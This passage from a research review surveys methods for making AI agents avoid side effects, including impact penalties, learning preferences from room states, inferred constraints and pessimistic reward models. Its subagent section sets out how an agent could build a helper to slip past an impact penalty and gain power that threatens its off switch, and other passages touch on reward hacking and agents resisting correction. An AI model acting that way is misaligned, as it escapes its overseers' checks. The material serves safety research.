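F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the discounted value of completing it from state s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as if each step had probability 1 − γ of being the last. The scale β is therefore the importance of future tasks relative to the current one.

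Krakovna and colleagues use a two-state world to show how easily this basic form leads to interference. The world starts in the first state and moves permanently to the second unless the agent prevents it. An agent that prevents the move can still complete a task in either state. With γ = 0.99, the agent does better by preventing the move unless tasks in the second state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks in the first.

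Comparing the agent with one that follows a baseline policy, which is usually to do nothing, removes this incentive in deterministic worlds. In the sushi test, a neural-network version of the method interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline policy and 0.05 times with it.

Both methods depend on which goals the designer includes. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a later version could learn the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, instead of treating all states as equally likely goals.

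### Whose options?

AUP and the future-task reward both measure what the agent itself could do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, point out that others have different abilities and needs. After finishing its task, their agent receives an extra reward for how well the people who come after it can do their own tasks. The extra reward is the average of V(s) over the people and goals the designer considers possible, multiplied by a "caring coefficient".

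They used a simulated kitchen to compare this with a version based on the agent's own future tasks. In one scenario, the agent is tall and the next user is short. An agent that protects its own options may put the salt back on the top shelf, where the next user needs an extra step to get it. In another, the agent has cooked with peanuts. The agent that protects its own options only wipes the surfaces, which takes one step and would be enough if the agent itself cooked next. A user with a peanut allergy then cannot cook. The considerate agent takes a second step to disinfect the kitchen. When the two users have the same abilities, as in a scenario about closing the fridge, the methods behave alike.

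AUP partly addresses this because it also penalises gains in the agent's abilities. An agent that takes control away from people usually increases its own abilities, as in the off-switch example, so the penalty protects people to some extent without any model of them. It doesn't help in the salt and peanut examples, where the agent's abilities barely change. Turner and colleagues also warn that effects far from the agent may not change its auxiliary values.

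A designer who wants to protect other people's options has to decide how to combine the options of different people. In another of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' examples, an agent plays with a doll and then leaves it somewhere for five others. If the agent maximises the average across the five, it puts the doll near the majority. If it prioritises the worst-off, it minimises the longest walk any of them has to make to the doll. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was. An agent that instead protects its own options puts the doll by its own door.

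Making the agent care more about others does not always help either. In a larger test, a small coefficient made the agent return a shared key, which reduced its own reward only slightly and helped the next agent a lot. A large coefficient made it carry materials for the next agent, and the average reward of the two fell. The method also needs a reasonable guess about what other people want, and a wrong guess can lead to harm. And because the agent receives the extra reward only on finishing, it may put off finishing if it expects a bad result for others.

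### Acting through a helper

If the penalty covers only the agent's own abilities, the agent might avoid it by building something else to do the work. Stuart Armstrong raises this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot presses a blue button, and its only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. It can build a second robot from nearby parts.

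With the stepwise baseline, the robot incurs no penalty once the helper is running, because it can choose the no-op on every turn from then on. Building the helper can also incur no penalty if the robot programs it to wait for two turns and then act without restriction. When the helper starts, the robot can still walk to the red button as quickly as before, so its auxiliary value has not changed. With inaction rollouts, the helper must preserve the robot's access to the red button while the robot stands idle, but it is otherwise unconstrained.

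The inaction baseline blocks only some of these tricks. Suppose the robot starts eight steps from the red button and the discount is 0.9, so its auxiliary value is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the robot's route to the blue button passes one step from the red one, this value rises to 0.9 and the robot is penalized for the increase. If a helper takes the route instead, the robot can stay where it is and its auxiliary value remains 0.43, provided it can't order the helper to press the red button. The penalty on losses is harder to avoid. A robot that gives its own legs to an independent helper can no longer reach the red button, and is penalized for that. Helpers therefore let an agent gain more power than the penalty should allow, which undermines the part of AUP meant to protect the off switch.

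Armstrong argues that the underlying problem can arise without a helper, because an agent can avoid the penalty by restricting its own future actions. For instance, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to press it.

One reply is to choose an auxiliary reward for being in any state except the one just before the helper exists. If the robot is simulated doing nothing, the world stays in that state without a helper but leaves it with one, so building a helper incurs a penalty. In a comment on the post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answers that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which may not exist. The penalty for building the helper would also have to exceed what the robot would lose by managing without one. Using the starting state instead would avoid needing a definition,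 but the penalty could still be too small, because the robot would incur it only once.

Armstrong worked out the helper's program by hand, for a world with one auxiliary goal. With many auxiliary goals, the helper would have to satisfy many constraints at once. The SafeLife agent can't build helpers, so the objection doesn't affect those results. The objection matters for agents capable enough to find such programs themselves. For them, even an imperfect helper would be enough if it incurred a smaller penalty than acting directly.

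### Versions since 2025

Recent work has mostly kept AUP's comparison with a default and changed what it compares or how heavily it weights the result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends AUP to agents that cannot see the whole state. The penalty is the average change in the agent's expected value for each auxiliary measure, given its beliefs before and after an action. If one measure is whether the off switch works, and an action lowers the agent's confidence that it does from 90% to 60%, that measure's expected value changes by 0.3.

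Nayebi also ranks the penalty instead of trading it off against the task. It comes fourth of five objectives, below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task. The weights are far enough apart that the smallest change that counts in the theory outweighs any possible gain on the task. The designer therefore doesn't have to tune λ carefully, but the omelette problem returns, because the agent would not break an egg to make an omelette if an auxiliary measure depended on whole eggs. Nayebi proves a limit on how often an agent with imperfectly learned objectives would violate the safety conditions, and extends the result to agents that create successors. The result is theoretical and depends on learning each objective accurately.

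*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but uses values the agent has learned in imagined situations, and penalises only negative effects. This leaves the agent free to improve things, but Turner and colleagues' argument implies that it also gives less protection against the agent disabling its off switch.

Two papers from late 2026 focus on harm to others rather than on the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) lets the agent pursue its own objective only through actions that treat the affected person acceptably. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. An explicit penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the rate at which agents granted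 favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic reports of the downstream errors that a favour had caused instead helped agents find safer ways to grant favours rather than refuse them.

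## Learning what people want left alone

An impact penalty only approximates what Lindner and colleagues call the environment reward, which covers everything outside the task. A designer can also try to learn that reward from people. Ordinary task demonstrations contain little evidence about it, so researchers have tried to infer it from the state in which people have left their surroundings, the limits they respect whatever they are doing, and their reactions when an agent causes a side effect.

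### Simulating the past

A household robot usually starts work in a room where someone has been living. If that person, Alice, did not care about a vase on her usual route, she would probably have broken it by now, so an intact vase is evidence that she does care. Shah and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It is a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in which the robot sees only the last state of Alice's trajectory, the room as the robot finds it, and has to infer what happened earlier.

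RLSP assumes that Alice started from some earlier state, took T steps and was noisily rational. Under any given weights w, each possible past then has a probability. The probability of the observed state s₀ is the sum over the pasts that end there:

P(s₀ | w) = Σ P(past | w), with the sum over all trajectories of T steps that end in s₀.

The algorithm looks for weights that make s₀ likely, while a normal prior pulls them towards zero. It begins with a guess and corrects it in small steps. In a deterministic world, each correction compares two sets of feature totals. One is the average over the pasts that end in s₀, with likelier pasts counting for more. The other is the average that the model predicts for Alice under the current weights, wherever she ends up. If the prediction contains more broken vases than the pasts that fit the room, the vase weight goes down. Once the weights have settled,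 the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task and maximises

r_Alice + λ·r_task,

where λ sets the importance of the task.

Suppose Alice has made one trip to a door. With the same invented numbers as before, the direct route is worth 4 to her before counting the vase it breaks, the detour is worth 2, and β is 1. The robot knows all this but not the vase weight, for which it has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. It sees Alice at the door and the vase intact. With a vase weight of 0, the model predicts 0.88 broken vases on average, but the only past consistent with the room has no broken vases, so the robot lowers its estimate of the weight. The estimate settles at about −3.7, where the prediction is 0.15 and the prior's pull toward 0 balances the evidence. If the robot can now save 2 steps by breaking the vase, it goes around, because breaking the vase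 would lose 3.7 to gain 2.

In this example, a single state is as informative as a full demonstration, because the condition of the vase shows which route Alice took. Seeing the vase intact after three trips would multiply the odds that she would lose 5 by breaking it, rather than nothing, by about 500.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in a gridworld version of the room, where the robot's task reward covered only the purple door. The algorithm inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot went round the vase. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets because most of Alice's possible routes crossed one, the kind of coincidence that leads designers to discard features.

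### The far-away vase

RLSP fails to protect the vase in a second room, where the vase is far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her goal but is on the robot's route. The vase would be intact whether or not Alice cared about it, so RLSP inferred a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its goal.

The table extends the earlier example to this case. When the vase is far away, the route on which Alice breaks it is ten steps longer than her direct route.

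| What the robot assumes about Alice's starting point | Vase survives if she is indifferent | Vase survives if breaking it costs her 5 | Inferred vase weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her direct route breaks the vase | 12% | 95% | −3.7 |
| The vase is far from her direct route | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | −0.001 |
| Either, with equal probability | 56% | 98% | −2.9 |

A robot that can save 2 steps by breaking the vase would do so only in the second case.

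The third row helps explain an odd result. A robot will not usually know where Alice started, so Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP with a uniform distribution over her possible starting states. In the first room, the weight on broken vases shrank, because in many of the possible pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. But in the second room, the robot avoided the vase. Under this distribution, Alice might have started at the purple door, and she would have broken the vase by taking the shortest route from there. The carpet weight also moved close to zero, because the possible pasts were more varied.

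Knowing less about the past therefore improved the robot's behaviour, but partly by luck. It spared the far-away vase because of trips that Alice had not actually made. If the vase had been something she wanted to get rid of, the robot would have protected it for the same reason.

What RLSP infers also depends on the assumed number of steps, T. If T is too small, RLSP learns little, since one or two actions could serve many purposes. If T is too large, it still infers correctly what the robot should not do, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice wants it intact. But it gets worse at inferring what Alice wants done, because doing so little in so much time suggests that she didn't want it much. In these gridworlds, a wrong T at worst made the robot act roughly as it would have with the task reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold in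 the real world, where people make long plans and a robot may see the results of only part of one.

RLSP can learn only about things that people could change and had some occasion to. For example, people want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of human activity, so the algorithm would not infer that they want it. The robot also needs a correct model of how its surroundings behave, because an intact vase is evidence that people took care not to break it only if broken vases do not mend themselves.

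### Combining the inferred reward with the task

RLSP usually infers a reward that is highest for the room as it is, because the algorithm assumes that Alice has been arranging the room to suit herself. A robot that maximised only this reward would often do nothing. In the doctoral dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls this a "status quo bias" and argues that a single state is best suited to showing what should stay as it is, and that a robot usually needs other evidence about what to change.

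Adding the task reward gives the robot a reason to act, but it requires choosing λ, which Shah and colleagues tuned in their experiments. They also tried centring the prior on the task reward, so that RLSP started from it and adjusted it to fit the room. The two methods performed about equally well, with some evidence that adding the rewards was more robust. Centring the prior on the task reward is also hard to justify, because Alice gives the robot a task when she wants something to change, so her reward for the room she has already arranged will predictably differ from the task reward.

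Another problem is that r_Alice includes whatever Alice was doing. If she was walking to the black door, RLSP may infer that being at the black door is good, and the robot may go there too. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting her reward into her own task and the conditions she always respects, such as not breaking vases, and giving the robot only the second part. They propose doing this by looking for what stays the same while people's goals vary, but they did not build it.

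### Learned features and dynamics

RLSP works through every possible state and relies on hand-written features, so it is practical only in small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces much of this with neural networks. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts by simulating backwards from the observed state. One network predicts the action that led to the current state, and another predicts the previous state. After a few steps back, the algorithm simulates forwards again, using the behaviour that the current reward weights imply. If those weights favour breaking the vase, it breaks in the forward runs but not in the backward runs, which must end with it whole, so the algorithm lowers the weight on breaking the vase.

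The features come from an autoencoder trained beforehand, mostly on random behaviour. Deep RLSP cannot learn the features and the weights together, because a single state contains too little information. A network that learned both could give the observed state a reward of 1 and every other state a reward of 0.

The main tests used simulated robots, including a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. Given ten states from a policy that had learned to run forwards, Deep RLSP produced a policy that scored 6,917, compared with 13,236 for the original. A simpler method, which rewards the robot for resembling the average of the observed states, scored 6,245. Given one state from a policy for running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. But Deep RLSP could reproduce a more unusual skill, balancing on the front leg, from a single state, and the simpler method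 could not. Further optimising the reward inferred for this skill made the behaviour worse, so the reward was adequate only under weak optimisation.

These tests measure skills, so they provide little evidence about side effects. For the vase rooms, the researchers went back to hand-written features, because nothing in an autoencoder's training would lead it to single out the locations that matter there. With those features, Deep RLSP behaved like RLSP in all five test environments, including the room with the far-away vase. The paper does not show whether learned features would represent a vase separately enough to protect it.

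The simpler method broke the vase in the first room. It sets each feature's weight in proportion to that feature's value in the observed state. The observed state had no broken vases, so the feature that counted them got a weight of zero. Lindner, Shah and colleagues point out that the method would probably have spared the vase if the feature had counted unbroken vases instead.

Deep RLSP also looks back only ten steps, because errors in the backward networks accumulate, and trials with up to thirty steps gave worse results. This limits what it can learn about what to leave alone, since the evidence is stronger the longer a thing has survived. Like RLSP, it assumes that one person produced the observed state by pursuing one set of preferences. But a room in a shared flat may reflect a compromise that none of the residents likes, and a busy person's room may be much messier than they want.

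### Limits that people respect in every task

A kitchen helper should not break plates, whether making toast or washing up. If people respect the same limits in every task, a learner can compare several tasks and attribute whatever they have in common to the environment reward.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) formalises this by writing the reward in each task as θ + R. The agent knows the task reward R, which changes between tasks. The intrinsic reward θ belongs to the person and stays the same. In the paper's example, a car parks successfully but boxes in its neighbours, because R covers parking but courtesy is part of θ. As elsewhere in IRL, the agent cannot identify θ by observing behaviour in a single task.

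If the agent could choose the tasks, it could find θ quickly by a form of bisection. Suppose the intrinsic reward for being in a room with a broken vase is −0.6, and the agent knows only that it is between −1 and 1. In each task, the person can stay in the room or leave for a place worth 0. If staying earns no task reward, the person leaves, so the value is below 0. At a task reward of 0.5 they still leave, so the value is below −0.5. At 0.75 they stay, so it is above −0.75. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks reduce it from 2 to about 0.002. Amin and colleagues show that one series of tasks can do this for all states at once.

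They acknowledge that choosing tasks so freely is a strong assumption. In their second setting, the tasks come from outside, and the agent proposes a policy for each one. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the largest loss the person accepts, the person demonstrates a better one. The agent makes at most on the order of d²·log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of features, however many tasks there are. It may never identify θ completely, because if it always gets similar tasks, it just learns to handle those. The guarantee requires that the person notice when a proposed policy is bad and that the features include everything the person cares about.

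Other researchers look for a constraint instead of a weight. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, use the example of a road accident that every car has to avoid, wherever it is going. Their method can recover an area guaranteed to lie within the truly forbidden one, so it may miss some of what is forbidden but does not forbid anything harmless.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, developed a version that works with neural networks. It relies on the fact that an expert who passes up an easy way to earn more task reward is probably avoiding something forbidden. The method is given the task reward. It first trains an agent to earn as much of that reward as it can under the current guess at the constraint, then changes the guess to penalise what the agent does and the expert does not.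 It repeats these two steps until the agent is about as safe as the expert.

With only one task, the method tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Suppose someone carrying a tray walks round both a vase and a rug. The learner can't tell which they were avoiding, so it may forbid both. If the same person crosses the rug in another task, the rug must be allowed, and only the vase might still be forbidden. Adding tasks quickly reduces these mistakes. If each task gives people a 30% chance of crossing a particular harmless spot, the probability that nobody has crossed it falls from 70% after one task to about 3% after ten independent tasks.

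Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside a wall counted as one violation of the constraint. An expert who respected the walls demonstrated ten tasks, each with a different combination of starting position and goal. A network trained on one task learned walls that did not exist, which would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Training ten networks separately and then averaging their outputs or taking the maximum also failed. A single network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in task performance and violations.

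This is good evidence that varied tasks can separate a real limit from a coincidence, at least when the task rewards are known exactly. But the goals all lay in one column of the maze, and walls blocked the way to them, so the tasks kept giving the robot a reason to go through a wall. The learner cannot detect a limit if no task gives the robot a reason to break it. If all ten tasks took place in the kitchen, the learner would learn nothing about the vase in the hall. Kim and colleagues' theory requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs to identify a constraint everywhere, and each expert must give up some reward to respect the constraint. The earlier room with 12 states would need 60 such policies if the robot had five actions.

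They consider this goal unnecessarily demanding. If future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones, an agent that learns from enough tasks will be nearly as safe as the experts on average. That guarantee doesn't cover a household robot that gets an unusual request.

A learner that compares tasks also can't distinguish a value from a habit that all the demonstrators share. If everyone who carries a tray takes the long way round an empty corner, the learner will treat the corner as forbidden, though this is at least a cautious mistake. David Lindner and others published a more cautious method in the same year. It treats all behaviour outside the demonstrations as unsafe and allows only mixtures of what the experts did. The method doesn't require the task rewards, but Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted like this may do very badly on a new task.

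### A separate penalty, learned from feedback

People can also tell an agent directly which of its actions cause unwanted side effects. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) proposed learning a penalty from such feedback and keeping it separate from the task reward. The same researchers developed the method further in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

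The agent collects feedback on its actions, trains a model to predict the penalty in situations it has not yet met, and then plans again. It chooses the plan with the smallest predicted penalty among those whose expected task reward is within a fixed distance δ, called the slack, of the best possible.

In Alice's room, the direct route is worth 4 and the detour is worth 2. With a slack of 2 or more, the robot takes the detour. With a slack of 1, only the direct route qualifies, and the robot breaks the vase however large the penalty is. To find the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects, the designer solves the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones, and takes the difference between the two best values. If the task is impossible without the harmful actions, no finite slack is enough, and a person has to set the slack.

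A slack is easier to interpret than the scale of an impact penalty because it is measured in the same units as the task. A user can decide that avoiding a side effect is worth two extra steps without comparing steps with broken vases. But the agent will use the whole slack even for a tiny reduction in side effects. It would give up half its task reward to remove the last slight stain from a rug if the slack allowed it.

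Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback in two simulations. In one, a robot pushes a box across a floor and dirties a rug if the box goes over it. In the other, a car splashes water when it drives fast through puddles, which is worse if pedestrians are near. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones 10.

| Feedback | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
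| Random queries | States the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can rarely give exact numbers |
| Strict approval | Rejects every action with a side effect | Mild and severe effects look alike |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe effects | The agent never learns about mild ones |
| Corrections | Stops the agent and names a better action | Needs constant supervision |
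| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task | No information about states the person did not visit |

Corrections needed the fewest samples. Random queries and strict approval reduced side effects substantially with 500 samples. Giving the agent more demonstrations did not always reduce side effects, because the demonstrations contained too few examples of what to avoid. The agent could also learn by trying actions in a simulator, but someone then had to program the penalties into it.

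When every route to the goal crossed a rug, strict approval did worse because the agent could not tell which rug mattered less. The same 2022 paper suggests that people can sometimes solve this problem by changing the environment, for example by rolling up a rug before the robot starts.

The simulations made learning fairly easy. In the box-pushing test, the model predicted the penalty from only two features, whether the robot was pushing the box and what surface it was on, and these were exactly the features that determined it. A designer who doesn't know what the side effects will be cannot choose the features so well. When the researchers removed the surface type from the agent's state, learning suffered, because the same action in the same apparent state was sometimes harmful and sometimes not.

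The method is also intended only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, since people generally have to see and judge an action before the agent can learn to avoid it. Feedback given after an irreplaceable vase is broken would come too late, although a person could reject the action in advance if the agent asked.

*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extended the approach by combining explicit and implicit feedback, and reduced side effects in four simulated domains. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended it to teams, applying learned penalties and slack where several agents' actions can together cause a side effect. Agents that coordinated caused fewer side effects than agents that learned separately.

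Delayed harm is still hard to handle, because the penalty has to attach to a single action with an immediate effect. One remedy is to trace the harm to its cause, as some of the automatic error reports in *The Helpful Agent Problem* did. A report that listed all recently edited files reduced the share of risky favours that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 25.5%, and one that identified the exact code responsible reduced it to 20.7%. This worked because the absent team's software had tests that failed when an agent broke something.

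## Treating an unlearned weight as unknown

However much a robot learns from people, it will encounter features it has no evidence about. A linear reward learner usually gives such a feature a weight of zero, the same weight it gives to a feature that people have shown they don't care about. Some researchers argue that this confuses a lack of evidence with a lack of value, and that the agent should treat the weight as unknown. In the earlier example, the vase weight had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and the agent used only the mean.

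The person in charge may be uncertain too. People who have almost no time to write down their preferences don't know which reward function represents those preferences, even if they could eventually work it out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses the term "specification uncertainty" for this.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applies the idea to rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, a robot has to reach a target and should stay on dirt rather than grass where it can. The designer writes the reward with only those two terrains in mind. If the robot later comes across lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in. With inverse reward design, the robot treats the written reward as evidence about the true one, but only for the kind of environment the designer had in mind.

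The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in that environment. Let v be the weights the designer wrote and w the true weights. F(v) is the list of average feature totals the robot collects in the designer's environment when it optimises v. Then

P(v | w) = exp(β·w·F(v)) / Σ exp(β·w·F(v′)), with the sum over all the weights v′ the designer could have written.

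This is the noisily rational model of human choice again, except that the person chooses a reward instead of a trajectory, and β measures how good the person is at designing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives a distribution over the true weights. If the designer's environment contains no lava, the robot's belief about the lava weight stays at the prior, as it did for the vase weight when no vase broke.

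How much evidence a zero weight provides about the designer's preferences depends on the test environment. Suppose a designer chooses between a vase weight of 0 and one of −5, and tests the robot in a room where the direct route is worth 4, before counting any vase, and the detour is worth 2. If a vase stands on the direct route and β is 1, a designer who doesn't mind broken vases chooses the zero weight with probability 0.88, and a designer who would lose 5 chooses it with probability 0.05. Observing a zero therefore raises the odds that the designer doesn't mind broken vases by a factor of about 19. If the room has no vase, both weights send the robot along the same route, so the zero provides no evidence about whether the designer minds.

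The sum in the formula takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of those rewards or use ordinary IRL as an approximation. In the second method, the robot works out how it would behave in the designer's environment and treats this behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

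"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the simplest version, each type of terrain, including lava, had its own feature. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. All the robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for a target.

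These tests show only that the robot avoids unfamiliar terrain, and in every test that terrain was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

### Turning uncertainty into caution

Knowing that a weight is uncertain doesn't by itself make an agent careful. In the vase example, the shortcut's reward exceeds the detour's by 2 + w, where w is the vase weight. This difference still averages 2, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* makes the same point, that planning on the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the average weights.

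The agent becomes more careful if it plans for bad outcomes, starts from a prior that expects disruption to be harmful, or can ask.

| How the agent decides | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 2 | 0 | Shortcut |
| Worst 5% of outcomes | −6.2 or lower | 0 | Detour |
| Average gain, with a prior mean of −3 | −1 | 0 | Detour |
| Asks first and gets a perfect answer | 2 + w, now known | 0 | Whichever is better |

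An agent that asks takes the shortcut only if w is above −2, which happens about 66% of the time. It gains 4.8 on average when it takes the shortcut and 0 otherwise, so its expected value before asking is about 3.15. Without the answer, its expected value would be 2. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 1.15. With a prior mean of −3, a perfect answer is worth even more, about 1.53, so an agent that expects harm still has a reason to ask.

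A prior protects the vase in this example only if its mean is below −2, so the designer needs a basis for choosing the mean. Shah proposes inferring a prior from how people have left their surroundings. The robot then updates that prior as it interacts with them. The weight of −3.7 inferred from Alice's room would be low enough.

### What counts as the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples several possible weight vectors from its distribution and picks the trajectory with the highest reward under the worst of them. It can choose the worst vector once for the whole trajectory or separately at each step. The second version is more cautious and was much more robust in their tests, because a single sampled vector did not have to contain the worst value for every type of terrain.

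Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. The table measures the shortcut's value relative to the detour, so the detour is worth 0. If the agent instead fixes the shortcut at 0, the detour is worth −2 − w. In the worst 5% of cases for the detour, the person likes broken vases and the detour is worth −10.2 or less, so the agent takes the shortcut. Whether worst-case planning protects the vase therefore depends on whether the agent treats the intact vase as the default, much as an impact penalty depends on its baseline.

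Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, including the robot's starting state and the average features from the training map. The average features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map. The researchers expect the right choice of reference point to depend on the situation.

An agent can avoid choosing a reference point by minimising its maximum regret, which is the most it could lose by picking one option instead of another. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that policies chosen this way came much closer to the best possible reward than policies chosen for their worst-case value. But an agent minimising regret would still break the vase. If w lies between −8.2 and 8.2, which covers the middle 90% of the prior, the agent could lose up to 6.2 by taking the shortcut and up to 10.2 by taking the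 detour, so it would take the shortcut.

### Pessimistic reward models

Researchers who train language models have adopted similar forms of pessimism. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score and no estimate of its own uncertainty, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) notes. One remedy is to train several reward models and compare their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining the scores are limits or approximations of one formula:

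pessimistic reward = −τ·log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where E is the average over the uncertain reward r, and a smaller τ means more pessimism. For very large τ, the result is the ordinary average. As τ approaches zero, it becomes the lowest score that any of the models gives. If r has a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ. The shortcut past the vase has a mean of 2 and a variance of 25, so its pessimistic reward is 2 − 12.5/τ, and the robot goes round if τ is below 6.25.

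Hahami and colleagues suggest tying τ to the strength of the penalty that training already applies for moving away from the original language model. That saves the designer a choice, but nothing guarantees that the resulting value is low enough to protect any particular thing. The estimate of uncertainty may also be poor. With five reward models, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

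*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that is highest for answers that differ from the original model's usual answers in ways those answers rarely differ from one another. For the robot, this penalty would be high for the first broken vase, because no vase broke in the training data.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use a second network to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train it to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so its predictions are worse on unusual ones. They then subtract the prediction error from the reward. In their main tests, a small language model wrote 512 answers to each question, and they selected the one with the highest reward. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

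| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus unfamiliarity | Most familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward and picking the most familiar answer worked best. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because the reward model was unreliable on questions much harder than those it was trained on. The tests concern wrong answers, not side effects, but they are good evidence that penalising unfamiliarity can limit the damage from a faulty reward. Yu and colleagues also criticise stricter methods, which keep the whole distribution of answers close to the original, for rejecting good answers that are only slightly unusual.

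### Learning the goal later

An agent that expects to learn more about the goal has a reason to be cautious even without a pessimistic prior or worst-case planning. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot updates its beliefs about the goal as the person acts. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and robot build a shape out of blocks, and the person's moves are evidence about which shape to build. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer.

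Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study a simple version in which the robot learns nothing about the true goal until the person reveals all of it at once. They prove that, until then, the robot should balance its expected reward against its ability to pursue the range of goals it might turn out to have. If the probability of learning the goal is p at every step, the best policy maximises

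R̄(s) − (p/(1 − p))·(V̄(b) − V̄(s)).

R̄(s) is the reward in state s averaged over the possible goals. V̄(s) is the average, over the same goals, of the most reward the robot could earn from s onwards. The baseline b is the state the robot would be in by now under some fixed policy, such as doing nothing. The robot also discounts the future more heavily, multiplying its usual discount factor by 1 − p.

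The formula resembles AUP, with p/(1 − p) in place of the λ that a designer would have to tune. The weight is 0.11 for p = 0.1 and 1 for p = 0.5. The paper states that the weight grows without limit as p approaches zero, but p/(1 − p) shrinks to zero. A weight of zero at p = 0 also fits the rest of the theory, since a robot that will never learn the true goal can do no better than maximise its average reward.

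Even under the neutral prior, the robot can have a reason to spare the vase if it will learn the vase weight only after crossing the room. Going round lets it break the vase later if the person turns out to like broken vases. Ignoring the effort of going back, this option is worth 1.99 on average. The robot should therefore decline a shortcut that saves one step but take one that saves two, which beats going round by 0.01. If it never expected to learn the weight, it would take either shortcut.

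The result doesn't justify every part of AUP. The baseline term is the same whatever the robot does, so it cannot affect the robot's choices, and the theorem doesn't help in choosing a baseline. Turner and colleagues say this choice remains "more of an art than a science". The formula also rewards gains in ability, whereas AUP penalises them. This is harmless in the model because the person reveals the goal regardless of what the robot does. But Turner and colleagues warn that a real robot that seeks more ability might prevent people from correcting it.

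They also compared AUP with an agent trained only on the task reward, in two gridworlds, one where the agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner and one where it could bump into a person. The score was the true reward over the first ten steps plus the most the agent could still earn once it knew the true goal. Across 1,000 random true goals, AUP scored higher 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% of the time in the person world. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. When the true goal penalised the side effect, AUP did much better than the task-reward agent in both worlds, and when they reversed that goal, it did only slightly worse.

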